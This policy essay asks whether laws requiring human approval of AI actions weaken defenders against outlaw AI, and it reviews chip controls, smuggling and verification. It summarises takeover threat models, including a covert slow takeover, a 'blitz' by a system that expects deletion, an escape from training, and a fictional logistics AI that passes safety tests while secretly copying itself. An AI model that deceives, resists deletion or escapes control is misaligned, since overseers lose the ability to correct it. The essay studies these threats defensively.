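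*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) is a forum post about whether good AI could protect people from hostile AI. It discusses filling the economy with well-aligned systems so that hostile ones find fewer ways to earn money, and raises two problems with this. Law-abiding systems can fill only the lawful niches, which leaves theft to the outlaws, and theft can be very profitable. A hostile AI might also need only a small economic footprint to take over, in which case it would not need to outgrow the well-aligned systems.

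### When one success is enough

Otto and SammyDMartin note that an attacker needs to get through only one of the many weak points that defenders must secure. They describe two ways an AI system might try to take over. In the first, it makes itself useful to companies and perhaps armed forces, conceals its aims, gathers factories and robots, and strikes once it is strong enough. In the second, which they call a "blitz", a less capable system attacks during or soon after its development with whatever it can reach. It might disable power and financial networks, blackmail people, or try to have someone synthesise a known pathogen. A system that expects its developers to delete it might attempt a blitz even if it were unlikely to succeed.

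During a slow takeover, the AI gains power largely through organisations that obey the law, so a mandate that a person approve its purchases and code changes gives that person repeated chances to notice something wrong. A blitz may leave no time for approval, and the outcome then depends mainly on how quickly defenders can respond.

Otto and SammyDMartin favour a "Swiss cheese" defence, in which several imperfect layers cover each other's holes. If three independent layers each miss one attack in ten, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But they warn that this defence fails if attackers can take over by winning in a single area of ability, such as hacking, manipulating people or inventing new technology. They call this the single domain theorem.

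The theorem establishes very little, because it follows from the meaning of "sufficient". If victory in a domain is sufficient for takeover, then an attacker who wins there takes over, whatever happens elsewhere. The substantial claims are that such a domain exists and that attackers can win in it, and both are assumptions of the theorem. Otto and SammyDMartin say it is unclear how strong an AI would have to be in any one domain, although they think the ability to make an extremely deadly bioweapon might plausibly be enough.

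The idea is still useful for deciding where to spend effort. Suppose there are five domains in which a successful attack would be catastrophic. Four have three layers of defence and the fifth has one. If an attacker tries once in each domain, and every layer misses one attack in ten, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 10.4%. Adding a fourth layer to each of the well-defended domains reduces this only to 10.0%, while adding a second layer to the weak one reduces it to 1.4%. Legislators could apply the same reasoning to mandates. Relaxing them in the four strong domains would barely improve safety, but a mandate that slowed defence in the fifth could greatly increase the risk.

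The number of attempts matters too. An attacker who has a one in a thousand chance of success per attempt and tries a thousand times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, provided the attempts are independent and nobody stops them. An outlaw with more computers can try more often, so its share of resources still matters somewhat. Defenders benefit if they can trace a failed attack and shut the attacker down before the next one.

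An attack within one domain can have several stages. In a hypothetical example from the forum post, an AI escapes from its training environment and persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. It then fires the weapon and threatens to do so again unless people obey. Defenders can stop the attack by preventing any one of the steps before the launch.

Otto and SammyDMartin estimate the offence-defence balance in several domains, and call their estimates speculative. They think biology strongly favours attackers and cybersecurity moderately favours them. They suspect that large-scale propaganda also favours attackers but are unsure, and they think the balance in physical defence depends on the context. They attribute none of these imbalances to human-involvement mandates. In biology, an attacker might design a pathogen faster than defenders can detect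 it and produce a vaccine. Removing a rule that a scientist must approve an AI system's vaccine design might save some time, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine.

Cybersecurity is a harder case for defenders of mandates. Much of what Otto and SammyDMartin hope for there is AI systems that detect unusual activity and repair vulnerabilities automatically, and requiring human approval would slow this work down. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly people can respond in practice.

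The forum post also contains a story in which human decisions come in time. A logistics system called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests but secretly aims to extend its own control. It hides copies of itself on other machines and exploits small flaws in the control systems of warehouses. One set of monitors detects odd encrypted traffic, another detects unusual use of computing power, and human operators isolate the servers before the AI can go further. This shows how people could fit into a layered defence. But LogiCore-7's speed is invented, so the story is no evidence that people would usually have enough time.

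### What the law lets a defender do

Otto and SammyDMartin call the legal position of the two sides a "fundamental asymmetry". An AI system that faithfully serves a person or company has to stay within the law because a court can hold its principal liable. A hostile AI can break into servers, manipulate people, and hire them with stolen money. The writers add that a very powerful defensive AI could not safely ignore even minor laws, because the public backlash might be so strong that the AI would have to take over the world itself to carry on.

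They describe five legal forms a defensive AI might take, modelled on the organisations that already fight criminals and enemies.

| Form | What it could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI security company | Protect its clients' systems against clear attackers | Few legal powers outside those systems |
| AI police | Use wider powers against a hostile AI that breaks the law | Must wait for a crime, and works only within its own territory |
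| AI army | Act against foreign opponents under the laws of war | Usually may not act against its own citizens, and risks starting a war |
| AI security service | Carry out secret operations at home or abroad | Discovery could escalate a conflict |
| AI sovereign | Exercise the functions of a state, or closely advise its leader | The constitution, and whether the public would accept it |

What defenders can do also depends on the hostile AI's owner. If the owner agrees that the AI has gone wrong, defenders can act with permission. But if the owner thinks it is harmless, or wants it to take over in the belief that it would run the world better, perhaps only the police could intervene, and only after it broke a law. They would then have no grounds to stop an AI that took over purely by lawful persuasion.

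Very few of these limits come from human-involvement mandates. If a legislature repealed every mandate, a security company would still have no right to break into a stranger's server, and French police would still have no powers in Brazil. The asymmetry is mainly an argument for giving defenders wider powers. Otto and SammyDMartin consider this, but warn that looser rules for defensive AI could be dangerous and might be hard to pass. A mandate does add a restriction, since the defender must also wait for a person. It would affect the AI sovereign much more, because a law that required people to make the decisions of government would rule out such an AI, which many people would consider a good reason to have the law.

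Lawful defenders also have advantages over outlaws. Otto and SammyDMartin mention money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Zuckerberg adds that defenders will be able to run the same models on more computers, and will sometimes have better models. These advantages answer the growth objection well, because an outlaw has to overcome them for years while it is still small. They are less reassuring against a single attack, because a government with a thousand times as many computers as its attacker could find and repair many more flaws and still miss the one the attacker uses.

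People may also cooperate with defenders more readily than with outlaws. In an online series about AI safety, the researcher Steve Byrnes listed advantages of out-of-control AI, including that it can steal resources, spread lies and start pandemics, and that it doesn't have to get people with different beliefs and goals to agree. A commenter, Max Ra, asked whether this was an advantage overall, since he expected people to be very hostile to any AI that they couldn't verify as good or that they caught cheating. Such hostility is plausible once the cheating is discovered, but it gives less protection while an AI is still successfully pretending to be trustworthy.

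### Would people trust their own defender?

Even a defender with every legal power it needs might be kept from using them. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful good AI could fail to protect the world from bad AI in many scenarios. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's. Byrnes attributes the problem partly to an imbalance between attack and defence and a lack of resources. Byrnes also thinks that people would not trust their good AGIs enough, and that responsible owners would be reluctant to use them aggressively.

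Byrnes thinks better cybersecurity, international coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve this. The options Byrnes thinks might work are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI, building friendly AGIs that do not accept human correction to handle the defence, or setting up an enormous defence system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. Byrnes doubts that people will carry out any of these, partly because small mistakes could be disastrous.

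This strengthens the worry that hostile AI would win, but it weakens the case for repealing mandates. Owners who distrust their AI will keep a person in charge whether or not the law requires it. A hospital director who would never let an AI system disconnect the hospital's network without asking will not start allowing it because the legislature has repealed a statute. Most of the delay would remain unless the director had good reason to trust the system.

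The distrust may also be justified. An AI system allowed to attack others aggressively without asking anyone would be extremely dangerous if it were misaligned. Byrnes's argument is therefore most worrying when the AI really is good but nobody can prove it. Requiring human approval then greatly hinders the AI and adds little protection. But the people deciding whether to require approval cannot easily tell that situation from one where approval is their only protection.

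### Does giving up regulation buy security?

Governments already make a version of this objection about rival countries. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls it the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country must give up safety oversight of AI to beat its rivals. In 2025, for example, US Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the belief depends on three assumptions: that the lead gained by deregulating will last, that oversight slows development enough to matter, and that the security gained by being first outweighs the new dangers of moving fast.

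Abiri argues against a lasting lead on the grounds that rivals catch up quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China at the time. Abiri attributes the narrower gap to falling costs, openly released models and researchers who change jobs.

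Zuckerberg agrees that competitors copy innovations within months, but he thinks even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" and that delaying American models by a month could be a serious risk. He and Abiri disagree about what a country could do with that lead. Abiri concedes that a short lead might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits, but expects it would mostly create new vulnerabilities.

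A mandate puts those who obey it at a disadvantage for as long as the law lasts, even if companies quickly copy each other's inventions. A company can copy a rival's better algorithm, but if the law requires it to have a human reviewer, it cannot copy the rival's decision to do without one. But outlaws can also copy the inventions of law-abiding laboratories. If a government drops its rules so that those laboratories can move faster, some of the extra progress will reach the outlaws it was worried about.

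On the second assumption, Abiri argues that well-designed regulation often causes little delay and can save time. After Congress began reforming American drug regulation in 1992, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Abiri credits clear requirements, fixed deadlines and enough resources to meet them. In China, Baidu waited roughly six months for a security assessment of its chatbot, but most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. Abiri accepts that bad regulation is costly, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

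These examples help less with human-involvement mandates than they might seem to. Drug approvals and security assessments mostly happen before a product goes on sale, so the delay is closer to a one-off loss, though it recurs with each new product. The growth arithmetic suggests that a one-off loss is tolerable. A rule that a person must approve each action of a system already in use causes delays every day. The drug example does suggest that staffing and deadlines can make human review much faster, but even ten minutes could be too long to wait during an attack on a computer network.

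Abiri's case against the third assumption has more to do with outlaws. To counter fake images and videos, Abiri recommends labels that record where a file came from, disclosure of how platforms recommend content, and legal liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. One existing safeguard against biological weapons is that companies that make DNA screen their orders. Such rules can weaken propagandists and terrorists who ignore them, because the platforms and DNA suppliers these outlaws rely on would obey.

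None of those measures requires a human decision-maker, so they support regulation in general more than mandates in particular. Abiri is also mainly concerned with rival states, which share an interest in avoiding catastrophe and can negotiate a slowdown if both want one. There is no obvious way to reach such an agreement with a criminal gang or an AI system running on stolen servers.

### Arming the law-abiding

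Some people have compared the idea of fighting dangerous AI with widely available good AI to arguments about guns. Zuckerberg proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety" in the *Wall Street Journal* of 28 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Three days later, in *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble*, which also appeared as Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, Wroe (2026) compared this with the American slogan that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun. He wrote that giving everyone access to the most powerful AI would be like handing very big guns to all 8.3 billion people on Earth.

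Wroe doubts that so many armed players would settle into a stable balance. Cold War strategists found it difficult with only two. Even if a balance were possible, he thinks cyberattacks and other violence might do permanent damage first. He also points out that people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model after downloading it, and that Zuckerberg made an exception for biological threats. Wroe argues that if the strategy cannot cope with the most dangerous use, it may not be reliable for cyberattacks either.

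In his August essay, Zuckerberg argues the opposite with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Similarly, he expects that giving everyone an AI cybersecurity expert would make computer systems safer, because people would use it to find and repair flaws. But the comparison is incomplete, because a court has a judge and agreed rules, and neither side can win by destroying the court. The owner of a computer network has no such protection from an attacker.

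Wroe and Zuckerberg are arguing about who should have powerful AI, which is not quite the same as arguing about mandates. A gun ban disarms the people who obey it, but a human-involvement mandate lets them keep their AI as long as a person helps operate it. The mandate is more like a rule that a guard, rather than an automatic turret, must fire the gun. The guard may be just as effective as the turret against a burglar and less likely to shoot an innocent visitor, but would be far too slow to stop an incoming missile.

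Opponents of gun laws often say that criminals will ignore them, and people make the same objection to human-involvement mandates. The objection applies to every law, including the law against burglary, so it counts against a mandate only where obeying the mandate leaves people less able to defend themselves.

Even then, a legislature could make exceptions to a mandate instead of repealing it. Drivers fleeing the police ignore speed limits, and police who obeyed the limits would seldom catch them, so many countries let the police exceed the limit in an emergency but keep it for everyone else. Similarly, a legislature could let an AI system make urgent security repairs without approval but still require a person to decide whether to dismiss a worker.

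The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* addresses both concerns in one proposal. It recommends independent review, audit logs, and stricter approval for more dangerous uses of high-risk AI. It also recommends restricting access to capabilities that mainly help attackers, and using more AI in cyber defence. Cyber operations would need approval, which could conflict with the recommendation on defence if the rules also covered defensive work that has to happen within seconds. Exempting that work would avoid the delay, but an AI system that can change a network without permission could do a great deal of harm if it was misaligned or an attacker gained control of it.

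## Stopping outlaws instead of matching them

Letting an AI system make urgent repairs without approval helps once an attack has begun. A government could also try to keep the attacker from getting a powerful AI system. If that worked, law-abiding people would not have to match the outlaws' speed and could keep their human-involvement mandates at little risk.

Christiano remarks that a majority can stop a minority. He thinks unscrupulous competitors would break the strategy-stealing assumption unless the majority agreed to "crush" them, and a majority that could do that would not need to copy their methods.

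Prevention also suits human officials better than defence because the work is slower. An attack on a network may be over in minutes, but a chip factory takes years to build and a large data centre takes many months, so a week's wait for an inspector's approval matters very little. But prevention works only if every dangerous AI project depends on something that officials can control at that pace. Most proposals choose the specialised chips that AI systems run on.

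### Yudkowsky's law on AI hardware

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for a sweeping version of this in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He expects a superintelligence, an AI system vastly smarter than people, to kill everyone no matter who builds it, because nobody knows how to control such a system and people may not get a second attempt. He therefore wants an international law that stops AI development before it reaches that point. Governments would gather the expensive chips that train and run large AI systems into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision.

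Yudkowsky aims the law at hardware because he thinks the supply of chips limits AI development. If one company closed, its rivals would buy its share of the chips, and Nvidia, the main supplier, would still sell everything it makes. If one researcher quit, someone else would make a different discovery a few months later, and AI would keep advancing. Land for data centres is plentiful, so a state that bans them may keep its electricity cheap but won't stop AI.

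Yudkowsky also thinks the law must apply everywhere. He would leave products that endanger only their buyers to the buyers, and products that harm bystanders, such as cigarettes, to cities or countries. But a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people on the other side of the world, so he thinks only a treaty would be enough. Its members would have to be willing to use force against violators. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he argues, the other powers should tell it to shut the site down and, if it refused, destroy the site with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he would not let that fear rule out a strike. He wants this force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", and he rejects violence by individuals, which he thinks would achieve nothing.

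This proposal goes well beyond stopping outlaws, because law-abiding developers would have to stop at the same line. It also sets a very high standard for enforcement. Yudkowsky points out that shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay the same outcome rather than save 5% of the people. By the same reasoning, a ban that missed a few capable projects would only delay the outcome, and the length of the delay would depend on the size of those projects.

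### Treating AI chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a narrower proposal, which is to deter rival superpowers but deny dangerous AI altogether to "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to go on competing with AI and want them to adopt it in their economies and armed forces.

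Hendrycks and colleagues base their proposal on the control of nuclear material. States that secured uranium could limit who built bombs, and they think AI chips have similar strategic importance. Governments would monitor chip shipments, keep inventories, and require chips to report their location. AI companies would guard the parameters of their best models, since anyone who stole them would not need to train a model. They would also detect and refuse malicious requests, much as DNA suppliers screen orders.

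This fits the problem of mandates better than Yudkowsky's ban does, because the law-abiding majority would keep using AI while outlaws had less access to it. Better protection of model parameters would also make it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself out of the company that runs it.

The comparison with uranium has a weakness, though. The amount of uranium a bomb needs is set by physics and barely changes, while the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Anyone who has a model's parameters can also copy them at almost no cost.

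### From the chip factory to the power switch

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains how such controls could work and where they would fail. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

Governments could control advanced chips from the factory onward because very few companies can make them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three firms make that memory. Inspectors could therefore record every new AI chip as it leaves the production line and follow it through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production at a handful of sites.

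Millions of chips are already in use, so inspectors would also have to find undeclared ones. They could search satellite images for cooling equipment, examine electricity records, interview staff and reward whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) also lists checking the records of companies that supply other specialised parts and looking for hidden rooms inside declared data centres. If every new chip went to a registered site, inspectors would need to search only once, when the agreement began.

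Once the chips are in known places, inspectors can check how their owners use them by installing cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning declared jobs to see whether they give the declared results. Some proposals would build chips that stop working unless an authority renews their licence. If nothing else gave enough assurance, the inspectors could cut the power to the whole building.

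Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips and supervising known sites would remain workable even if dangerous projects needed far fewer chips. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not legal obstacles or what governments would do after finding a violation.

### What a mandate would need beside it

A human-involvement mandate does none of this by itself. California's SB 947 requires employers to gather evidence before dismissing a worker, but it doesn't help officials locate the world's chips. Even a law requiring a person to be in charge of every AI experiment would have that effect only in laboratories that obeyed it.

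A government that relied on a broad mandate would therefore also need a register of chips and their owners, the right to inspect data centres and shut them down, and penalties for anyone who supplies an unregistered site. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers. Other countries would need similar laws, or outlaws would move to wherever the law was weakest. All these measures could exist without a mandate, and they would weaken outlaws just as much.

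A mandate can still help stop a misaligned AI system that counting chips would miss. If the system runs in a respectable company's registered data centre, every chip will be where it should be. This is a realistic worry, because some AI systems broke rules inside their developers' own tests in 2026. Stopping such a system depends on someone checking what it does, and a mandate can require that. An on-site inspector could also confirm that the company obeys the mandate, which is otherwise hard for an outsider to do.

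### Who has the chips

The research group Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies have a lot to lose, so regulators could cover most of the supply by dealing with a few firms in one country.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies, which still leaves 4.5 million. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, but they think something like a million chips may remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is. Epoch AI has located only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities that it could verify from public sources.

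The big companies also rent out many of their chips, so others can use chips they don't own. Chip Briefing, a newsletter, describes in its *Weekly* how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud service. This came to light only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. A gang, or an AI system with stolen money, could rent chips the same way under a false name. The newsletter recommends that cloud companies verify their customers and report them to the authorities. That would help, though a good false identity might still pass.

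### What smuggling shows about chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the results are the best available evidence on whether governments can keep chips from someone who wants them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's computing power and roughly a third of China's.

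The researchers reached their estimate in two ways. They added up publicly alleged diversions, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. They also estimated sales in China from reports about the number of dealers and the size of their orders. The two methods roughly agree, giving about 530,000 and 700,000, but both depend heavily on guesses. For example, the researchers assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of diversions, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

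Trade records also point to large flows of smuggled chips. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had stopped servers worth $12.2 million falsely declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That is about 0.4% of the gap between the two countries' figures.

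Counting chips can be hard even for their manufacturer. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia audited the firm in late 2025 at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of them, more than a large AI project would have needed a few years ago. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified substantially all of the chips, but it has not said how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

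Much of China's access to chips is legal. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented remotely make up almost half of China's computing power, and renting is generally lawful if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that the US government began requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil on 16 November 2026. It also reports that Chinese dealers offered restricted chips to Russia.

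These figures show that many restricted chips are smuggled when a large country wants them, but smuggling should be harder under a treaty that China supported. Selling these chips is currently legal inside China, so smugglers have to hide only from governments along the way. Under such a treaty, Chinese police would look for the dealers too. Today's buyers are also mostly companies with billions of dollars and ordinary commercial reasons to want chips. A criminal gang would have less money and could not advertise for suppliers so openly.

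But it would not need 660,000 chips. One case in Epoch AI's list involves about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, a hundred would cost $2.5 million, which many criminal groups could afford.

### How small a site can hide

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building so small. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one.

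Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, four would cap the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach the lowest and highest caps, assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum for typical training work.

| H100-equivalents | What an observer would see | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
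|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days | 790 years |
| 1,000 | A building with chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | A small building with unusually large cooling equipment | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A very large site drawing 100 megawatts or more | 7 hours | 290 days |

A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would be fairly easy to enforce, because only an enormous site could cross it within a year, but it would let everyone legally build much more powerful models. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would be far more restrictive, and an outlaw with a thousand chips could cross it in a month without being noticed by satellites. Inspectors would then have to rely on keeping the outlaw from getting the chips rather than on finding the site.

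Deliberate hiding makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be hard to conceal. They warn that the figure for unconcealed sites rests on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity may not be a major obstacle for a state. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce that much.

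*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically possible, but only under demanding conditions. Large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater. Repairs would be much easier in a mine or an excavated cavern, and the owner could disguise the digging as ordinary construction. Few gangs could build either kind of site, so the danger at this scale comes mainly from states. Other outlaws can hide by keeping their operations small.

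### Downloading a model instead of training one

An outlaw does not have to train a model if someone else has published a good enough one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trailed proprietary ones on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a publicly available proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

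Other measurements show a slightly wider gap. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private tests. The private tests are probably more reliable, because developers may have unintentionally trained on the public questions. Raschka notes that laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

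Running a published model takes little hardware. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they fit in the memory of 16 H100s, or two ordinary servers, which would cost about $400,000 at the price above. One proposed treaty would monitor any group of chips that large, but satellites could not find such a group. An outlaw would need far more chips to run many thousands of copies at once, so chip controls would still limit the size of an attack even when they could not prevent it.

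A government could ban companies from openly releasing powerful models, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. The ban would also have to be international. If only the United States banned open releases, outlaws could still use the Chinese model Kimi and would be no further behind than they are now.

A lag of three to ten months protects people more against some kinds of harm than others. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the newer model to find and repair flaws before outlaws have anything as good. An outlaw that depends on published models can't overtake the companies that publish them, however fast it works, so the earlier argument about compounding growth does not apply to its model. The lag helps much less against a pathogen. If a certain level of ability is enough to design one, the lag only delays outlaws from reaching that level, even if better models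 exist elsewhere.

### A threshold that has to keep falling

The cost of using AI is also falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a test of doctoral-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

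Costs fall fastest when a level of ability is new, dropping about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

Suppose some dangerous task needs 10,000 chips today, about as many as the smallest site inspectors can expect to find. If the number needed fell 13-fold a year, a hundred chips would be enough in less than two years. If it fell 4.7-fold a year, that would take three years. Any fixed limit on computing power would therefore stop protecting people soon after governments agreed on it, and negotiating a treaty could easily take longer than those two or three years.

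This probably exaggerates the speed. Prices include profit margins, which can shrink without any change in the number of chips. Some of the fall in prices comes from better chips, which a limit stated in H100-equivalents already accounts for. Roodman and Bye also measured the cost of running models, while most proposed ceilings apply to training them.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gives another reason for doubt. Using 21,024 posted prices, he found that the quality-adjusted price of AI services fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. At that rate, it would take a little over six years to get from 10,000 chips to a hundred. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models generate much more text as they reason. His figures matter here because a serious attack is a long task, while benchmark questions are short. But someone who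 only wants to do what was possible last year does not need a newer model. Roodman and Bye's question is therefore more relevant to a fixed danger, even if their answer of 13-fold is too high.

Governments could lower the limit every year. Once it fell below about a thousand chips, they would have to depend almost entirely on tracking each chip from the factory, which would do nothing about the chips already missing.

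### The state that signs and cheats

A government that breaks an agreement is a different problem from a gang, because it controls the police who would normally investigate. It can pay for its own power stations and keep foreign inspectors out. It may also be able to make its own chips, although Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading producer, to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China as a whole had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented ones, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Nobody can keep an actor of that size small, so other countries can only persuade or deter it.

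The United States would be at least as hard to police. Its companies own most of the world's computing power, so a treaty on hardware would give China little assurance unless China could inspect American data centres.

In November 2026 the United States and China appeared to agree on a human-involvement rule for their armed forces. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account of the talks said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). But Voice of America reported that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the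 talks. Neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Even a detailed treaty requiring human approval would be hard to verify, because a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't. An army could obey the rule for years, then remove the approval step with a software update on the first day of a war. Each side would therefore have a reason to keep that update ready in case the other does, and the treaty would mainly restrain them in peacetime. That restraint would still be worth having, since an automated system could start a war by mistake.

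Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence instead. They think that if any state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or by bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading powers. Deterrence doesn't require a treaty, so there is no agreement to cheat on. But rivals can sabotage only a project they know about, which is why they want governments to make their data centres more transparent. A state that hid 50,000 chips in a mine could evade the threat of sabotage as well as the treaty.

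### What would show whether outlaws can be kept small

Prevention can work if causing a catastrophe takes more computing power than anyone could acquire and use without the authorities noticing. Governments can then keep outlaws from getting enough to be dangerous, and can safely mandate extensive human involvement. Otherwise, law-abiding people need defences that work against an outlaw who already has that much computing power.

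Existing research gives a rough idea of how many chips outlaws could hide, but very little idea of how many they would need for an attack. To improve both estimates, governments could hide chips in groups of different sizes, without telling their own inspectors where, and record how many groups the inspectors found. They could also give the best open-weight model a fixed number of chips, have it attack realistic copies of defended networks, and repeat the test with more chips. Tests involving biological weapons would have to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous steps.

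They would need to repeat these tests at least once a year because costs fall quickly. If a published model could bring down a national power grid using 16 chips, no system for counting chips would keep that ability from a determined gang. If it took 100,000 chips, hardly anyone but a large state could manage it, and the main task would be to watch and deter those states.

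## Human checkpoints that an outlaw still has to pass

An outlaw with a few dozen chips and a downloaded model still needs a bank to move its money, a cloud company to rent it more chips and suppliers to ship it goods. Some of its requests will reach a human checkpoint, which is a step in someone else's process that a person must approve. A legislature can create more checkpoints by requiring banks, suppliers and others to have a person approve certain requests. Such a mandate can constrain an outlaw that has no intention of obeying it, because the people the outlaw deals with do obey.

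### Rules for the people an outlaw deals with

A rule that binds the operator of a misaligned AI system can limit what the system takes with it when it escapes. If a person must approve every password and payment card an AI agent receives, the agent will probably have few of them. Once it has escaped, any further limits have to come from the strangers it deals with.

This way of enforcing law is much older than AI. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) asks when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers but might be able to prevent the misconduct, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) describes legal systems that deny disobedient people the benefits of cooperation instead of using physical force against them, with examples going back to medieval Iceland. Outcasting seems well suited to AI because a bank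 can refuse to open an account for an AI system on stolen servers, even though nobody can imprison it.

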